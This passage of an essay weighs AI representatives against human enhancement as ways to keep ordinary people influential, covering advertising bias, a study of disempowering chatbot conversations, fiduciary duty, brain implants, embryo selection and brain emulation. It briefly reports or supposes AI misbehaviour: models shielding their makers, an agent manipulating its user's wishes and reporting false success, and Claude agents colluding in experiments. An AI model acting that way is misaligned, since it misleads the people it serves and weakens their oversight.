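The company that provides a representative has interests of its own. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that by May, ChatGPT showed labelled advertisements below its answers to users on the free and Go plans, and that Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements they see. It found no public documentation of a system in which advertisers bid to put their message inside the answer. Such a system would be far more worrying in an agent that chooses someone's insurer.

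Bias can also appear without any advertiser. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some companies' language models play down controversies about the companies that made them. It leaves open why only some do, and whether this behavior is an unintended result of training.

Users can counter some of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except for harmful products. But the user still has to suspect a bias and know what to ask for, and people delegate partly to avoid thinking about such things.

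### Advice that changes what people want

A representative that talks every day to the person it acts for can influence the wishes it is supposed to carry out. If the tenant's agent can't get the boiler fixed, it might persuade her that she doesn't mind the cold and then report success.

The best data on such influence come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. One Claude model discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the conversation might distort the user's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions and actions.

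Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate for actions was about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the rate for moral judgement fell in between. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs would mean 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software.

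Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and few people return to a chatbot to report regret. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

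Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk. Only users who had acted or judged against their values, and who often said they regretted it, rated their conversations worse than average. A company that trains its model to please users therefore can't rely on their ratings to correct the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

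This evidence comes from ordinary chats, most of which did not involve bargaining or politics. An AI representative would know more about its user and act for her, so the rates could be higher. But its developer could reduce them by having it record her goals at the start and remind her of them whenever it proposes a change.

### Judging work one no longer does

Even people who build AI can't read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading all of the output would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Employees have started building tools to monitor their agents instead. A tenant with a job and two children won't build tools to monitor the agent that handles her lease.

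The tenant could approve one plan for the whole negotiation, as Anthropic recommends for long tasks, and set her limits and priorities in one sitting. She would still struggle to judge the result if she had never negotiated a lease herself.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. People who have satellite navigation, in their example, can forget how to steer by the stars without losing influence. By that standard, the tenant can safely forget how to draft a lease, but she still needs to be able to tell whether she is being cheated. A consumer group could help by sending out testers who pose as tenants with known limits and publishing how often each company's agent revealed those limits.

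### Duties of loyalty, local models and public models

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests before their own. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers owe their users the same loyalty. A developer that profits when people keep using its product, and also controls what shapes their judgement, has a conflict of interest even if nobody is harmed. Making one model less flattering doesn't remove the conflict, because the same company still makes the next decision. The paper therefore calls for independent reviews of how developers train and test their models, and for written reasons whenever developers put engagement ahead of users' interests.

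A duty of loyalty can be hard to impose, as the US found with financial advisers. In 2015, White House economists estimated that advisers with conflicts of interest cost retirement savers about one percentage point of return, or $17 billion in total, each year. The next year, the Labor Department issued a rule requiring retirement advisers to act in their clients' best interest. Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. A duty of loyalty also doesn't make agents equal, since a landlord's AI would owe the landlord the same loyalty that a tenant's AI would owe the tenant.

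A tenant could avoid some conflicts by running a model on her own computer, where no company can read her instructions or insert advertisements. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most faithful model in Liu's tests, can run this way. Its success rate was 75 percent, almost twice that of a much larger OpenAI model. A compressed version needs about 13 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has, though compression might make it less reliable. But Google still trained the model, and the results of Project Deal suggest that a tenant using a small model would lose money to a landlord using a leading one.

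Governments could also provide representatives. Swiss public universities released a language model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data, so outsiders can check what went into it. A public model would be least trustworthy when its user was in a dispute with the government. American states already pay public defenders to oppose the states' own prosecutors. Many of these defenders are loyal and capable but have far too many cases. A government could similarly weaken a public AI representative by giving it too little computing power.

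### When the principal has little to offer

A good agent can win its principal more of what is available, but it doesn't decide how much that is. The tenant's rent will be

*p* = *m* + (1 − *β*)(*L* − *m*)

where *L* is the most she would pay, *m* is the least the landlord would accept, and *β* is the share of the gap between them that her agent wins. With *L* at $1,650 and *m* at $1,550, an agent that wins half the gap gets her a rent of $1,600, and one that wins 70 percent gets $1,580. Now suppose an AI company offers the landlord $1,640 to house its engineers. The landlord won't accept less than that, so the two agents get her $1,645 and $1,643. The better agent used to save her $20 a month and now saves $2. If the company offers $1,700, a faithful agent can only tell her to move.

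Agents could help tenants bargain together. Each of a landlord's 200 tenants could authorise her agent to refuse renewal if at least 100 others did the same. No tenant would have to take the risk alone, and 100 empty flats would cost the landlord about $160,000 a month. Agents might arrange this in a night, while a human organiser takes months. But the plan works only because the tenants have rent to withhold. Landlords can also use software to coordinate. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. The company agreed to restrictions in 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Agents might also collude without being instructed to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in its experiments with groups of Claude agents.

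Legal rights can give people leverage even if they have little money. In 2017 New York City began providing free lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction, and in the programme's early years 84 percent of those with a lawyer kept their homes. Some would have kept them anyway, but a lawyer can find a fault in the landlord's case and ask a judge to stop the eviction. An AI representative could bring this kind of help to far more people, if the law still protects tenants and the courts still enforce it.

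If AI representatives lobbied legislators for everyone, each argument could carry less weight. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. If every citizen's AI sent a well-written letter about every bill, legislators would probably have their own AI summarise them, and they could ignore the summary. They would find it harder to ignore an AI that told the citizen it represents, before the next election, how their legislators had voted, because each citizen has only one vote and AI can't produce more.

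Something similar might work in markets between agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such markets to worsen inequality unless they are well designed, and consider auctions as a way to share resources fairly. Suppose every person's agent received the same budget of credits each month to bid for clinic appointments, places at good schools or time on a public computer. The credits would give someone with no job or savings something to bargain with, as long as she couldn't sell them and the government kept issuing them.

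## Enhancing human abilities

Another plan is to make people themselves more capable, rather than have AI represent them, so that institutions keep needing human judgement. Elon Musk gives this as the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him saying that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that an implant could make them "symbiotic with AI". *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, describes the same hope among Silicon Valley technologists. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued that merging with AI may be the most natural way for people to avoid ending up as its pets. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt advanced AI and use the time to make people smarter.

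The three main proposals for enhancing human abilities are connecting brains to computers, choosing or editing genes, and copying a brain into software. Brain implants already help some paralysed people a great deal, but none of the three looks likely to keep healthy people level with AI.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records the activity of neurons, which software turns into words, cursor movements or other commands. Counts of people with implanted interfaces depend on what researchers include. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader one that found 214.

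The number of people with brain implants is growing quickly. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By November it had more than 30 and had US permission for its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In China, about 120 people have had an implant for over a month and still have it, the scientist Hong Bo told reporters (澎湃新闻, *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年*, 2026). The worldwide total is therefore probably a few hundred, nearly all of them people with paralysis or another serious condition. China approved the first implant for commercial sale in March, according to The Standard's *China approves market launch of brain computer interface medical device*. The implant controls a glove that helps people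 with spinal injuries grip, and doctors had prescribed it 12 times by November.

The best evidence from daily life comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* that he used his brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. When he tried to speak, the system turned his brain activity into text at an average of 56 words per minute. In tests where he read sentences from a screen, it got over 99 percent of words right when he voiced them, at about 31 words per minute, and 96.5 percent when he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words per minute. In everyday use, he rated 53 percent of his sentences as correct without any fixes and fixed another 13 percent.

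Other implants have been faster but less accurate. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes one that reached 78 words per minute but got a quarter of the words wrong. A typing implant reached about 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

Zheng and Meister convert such speeds into bits. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so at five characters a word, the speeds compare as follows:

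| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | About 2 |
| Speech implant in daily use | 56 | About 5 |
| Faster speech implant | 78 | About 6.5, less the errors |
| Expert typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable spoken presentation | 160 | About 13 |

*What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count its sounds and 13 if they count its words. Card's participant managed 2.9 bits per second when moving a cursor. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 in the company's own test, where its engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

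The fastest claimed rate is for an implant that reads inner speech, so users only have to think the words. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* gives a rate of 120 to 150 words per minute, more than twice what Card's participant averaged. Even if other researchers confirm this rate, it would only match the speed of ordinary conversation.

Any of these implants could be life-changing for someone who can't speak, but they are slower than a healthy office worker's own voice. They also require brain surgery, which carries risks. In BrainGate, a long-running American trial, 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, in about 33 years of combined use.

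### Why a faster connection doesn't speed up judgement

Brain implants will improve, and one may eventually let people communicate faster than they can speak. That would help healthy people only if the mouth and hands limit their speed, and Zheng and Meister argue that they don't. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards.

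The most telling example is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the contestant spent about 5.5 seconds looking. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Looking took about as long as solving, whereas it should have taken far less time if his hands were the bottleneck.

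The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Matt Angle, who runs the high-speed implant company Paradromics, has good reason to dispute a low estimate, but he accepts a range of 10 to 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that implants still need to be fast because reading even a slow decision accurately takes detailed recordings, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that holds very little information. He also thinks disabled people want to feel that they are moving and seeing for themselves, which takes far more data than giving orders to a robot.

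*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) leaves open whether people might still have a faster stream of thought that never reaches their behaviour, but describes a further obstacle. A word can be active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, because she is reading it or because she has decided to keep it to herself. She has to select and confirm the word before it counts as hers, and that takes time however many electrodes she has. Software that predicts what she wants can reduce the number of confirmations, but if it removes them all, it gains speed by choosing for her.

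People spend most of the time on a difficult decision reading and thinking. An official might spend 170 seconds reading and thinking about a disability claim and ten seconds typing her answer. An implant that made typing instantaneous would let her handle 6 percent more claims, but an AI system that needed one second per claim would still be 170 times as fast. Writing the claimant's file straight into her memory would save more time, but nobody knows how to do that. Jiang argues that physical skills, at least, can't simply be uploaded, because learning one also involves adjusting muscles, senses and reflexes to one another.

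AI growth would soon offset even a large gain in human ability. If an implant doubled what everyone could do, the capacity to run AI agents would also double in less than six months at its recent pace.

### Choosing embryos

Couples who use IVF often have several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each. A polygenic score combines thousands of small genetic differences into a prediction of a trait such as height or intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing the embryo with the highest score. Their calculation amounts to

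*gain* = *c*(*n*) · 15 · √(*R*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. *R*² is the fraction of the variation in IQ between people that the genetic score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variation of the whole population. *c*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos is above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

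| Variation the score predicts | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equivalent to Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 4.2 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 16% | 2.4 points | 6.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 4% | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 5.3 points |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 60 percent, so improving the score used to choose matters more than having more embryos. Few couples have even ten embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth.

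Scores have improved since 2014, but the size of the improvement is disputed. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the top-scoring embryo would exceed the average by about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the company Heliospect Genomics was promising prospective clients a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos, and charging up to $50,000 to test 100. By the formula, a six-point gain requires a score that predicts about 14 percent of the variation.

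The main dispute is whether a genetic score that works across a population also works between siblings. Educated parents pass on their genes and also tend to fill their homes with books, so a score can pick up the effect of the books. A 2022 study of three million people found that the link between a score for years of schooling and actual schooling was only about half as strong after accounting for the parents' genes. If the same held for IQ, Heliospect's six points would shrink to about three. Companies can test their scores on siblings, but independent researchers need to confirm the results. Most scores also predict less accurately for people without European ancestry. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against using such scores to choose embryos in clinics.

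Even if the six-point gain is real, the effect on a whole country would be tiny. About 2.6 percent of American babies come from IVF, so if every one of them gained six points, the average for all newborns would rise by 0.16 points. The effect at the top would be larger, since a six-point shift more than triples the share of a group that scores above 145. That might produce more great scientists, but it would give most people no extra influence.

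The bigger problem is that embryo selection takes too long. A child from an embryo chosen today would turn 18 in 2045. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The child would still be a baby then. A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was much more cautious. Its median date for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. By then, the child would have worked for only a few years. Embryo selection could help people keep up only if governments held AI back for decades, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wants.

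Repeated selection might achieve more. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, making new embryos from them and choosing again. They estimated that five rounds could add at most about 65 IQ points. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but even if this worked in humans, the children would need two decades to grow up. Gene editing has the same delay, and no single edit would do much, because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. He had tried to alter just one gene, to protect the babies from HIV.

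### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Researchers would scan an adult's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, and the copy could start work at once.

Researchers are a long way from simulating a human brain. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986. In October 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simplified simulation from that map, and it correctly predicted which neurons are involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

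The amount of data is also daunting. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume. In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute simulated a mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on a Japanese supercomputer, but they assembled its wiring from data on many animals, so it was not a copy of any particular mouse.

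A wiring map also leaves out much of what makes a brain work, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. AI might solve these problems quickly, but an AI capable of that could probably do most other work too. Emulation would then come too late to protect anyone's bargaining position.

If it did come first, it might still not keep wages up. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that competition among emulations would push pay down to the cost of running them. If clients pay a lawyer $200 an hour and running a copy of her costs $5 an hour, whoever has the right to copy her makes $195 an hour on each copy, so more copies enter the market and the price drops. Making more copies stays profitable until the price nears $5, which few human lawyers could live on. Restrepo's model sets the same kind of ceiling on pay, with AI in place of copied minds.

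Hanson expects ordinary people to live on investments, at least for a while, and most emulations to be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. Human minds would still do the work, but most people would have no part in it.

Copying would also cause trouble for elections. If each copy could vote, a candidate could easily win by making a million copies of himself the night before. A government could deny emulations the vote, but that would leave most of the working population without a say. It could instead control who makes copies, but that would give it enormous power over emulations. Whoever owned the computers could also pause, alter or delete the copies, so emulations would have less protection than any human worker.

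### Centaur chess

Some people hope, more modestly, that ordinary people can stay useful by working closely with machines. The best-known evidence came from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult chess software. Players later called such human–machine teams centaurs. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They won because they were good at running the programs and deciding which one to trust. In a large 2014 tournament, centaurs still won more games than engines playing alone.

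That advantage has since mostly disappeared. An engine playing alone won a similar tournament in 2017. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think about each move, top-level games now nearly always end in a draw. A skilled player can still choose an unusual opening or decide which positions the engine should examine longest, and Jon Edwards won the world correspondence title in 2022 after working hard on such choices. But with so many draws, it is hard to show that the human adds anything over a strong engine given the same time and hardware. The person can help only when the engine is wrong and she can tell, which is now rare, and she may make things worse each time she overrules it.

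People could still help chess engines play better for nearly 20 years after Kasparov's defeat. They might remain useful for longer in work with vaguer goals than checkmate, but experiments on human–AI teams making ordinary decisions give little reason for confidence.

People have kept control of chess without having to play better than machines. Human federations write the rules, ban engines from tournaments and crown a human champion, and spectators prefer to watch people. This is encouraging for sport and art, but work such as setting insurance premiums has no audience that wants to watch a person do it.

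### Unequal access and pressure to enhance

If enhancement did work, the first people to benefit would probably be rich. They could keep their bottleneck jobs after everyone else had lost theirs, which would concentrate power. Prices might fall, as they did for glasses, and insurers could share the cost. A Shanghai health insurance scheme already covers up to 30 percent of the price of China's approved implant, according to 澎湃新闻. A poorer person could catch up by getting an implant once she could afford it, but she could never catch up through embryo selection, because that choice is made before birth.

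Competition would also pressure people who would rather not be enhanced. Imagine two equally good lawyers competing for a promotion worth $300,000. If only one of them gets a $50,000 implant, her chance of winning rises to 80 percent.

| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
|---|---|---|
| She has no implant | She can expect $150,000 | She can expect $60,000 |
| She has an implant | She can expect $190,000 | She can expect $100,000 |

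Each lawyer is better off getting the implant whatever the other does, so both get one. Their chances are even again, but each is $50,000 worse off than if neither had. They also bear the surgical risk, while their firm benefits from faster lawyers.

Banning employers from requiring implants would help only partly, since nobody in this example requires them. A country with a strict ban might also lose business to countries without one. Unlike limits on AI, enhancement would easily survive competition, but it would be difficult to protect people who refuse it.

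### Whether an altered person's influence is still human

Card's participant uses an implant to write emails, joke with his family and do his job, and his influence is clearly still human. How someone's parents chose an embryo also doesn't seem to affect whether that person's influence is human. The cases are harder when a device changes what a person wants.

In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. When they turned it off, he was calm and rational but too disabled to look after himself. They had to decide which state he should be in when he chose between the two, and asked him while the stimulator was off. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric ward. This respected his judgement because he could return to his earlier state of mind to decide. Someone whose implant had permanently changed her values could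 not do that.

She might still be happy with the change. People change their values through education, religion or having children without losing their vote. The difference is that one company could update the software in a million implants overnight. If the update made owners slightly keener on the company's products or its favoured candidate, each owner would experience the new wish as her own. The company would gain some of the real authority over their lives, even though they kept the formal authority.

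Depending on a supplier is a problem even when the supplier is honest. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind electronic retinas went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. An implant can also reveal things its owner never chose to express, such as tiredness, anger or an unspoken word, and an employer would find that information useful. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

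Much therefore depends on who controls the settings. Card's participant decides when to turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from recording him. A worker whose employer paid for her implant might not get that choice, and if she had the implant removed, she could lose the job she got it for.
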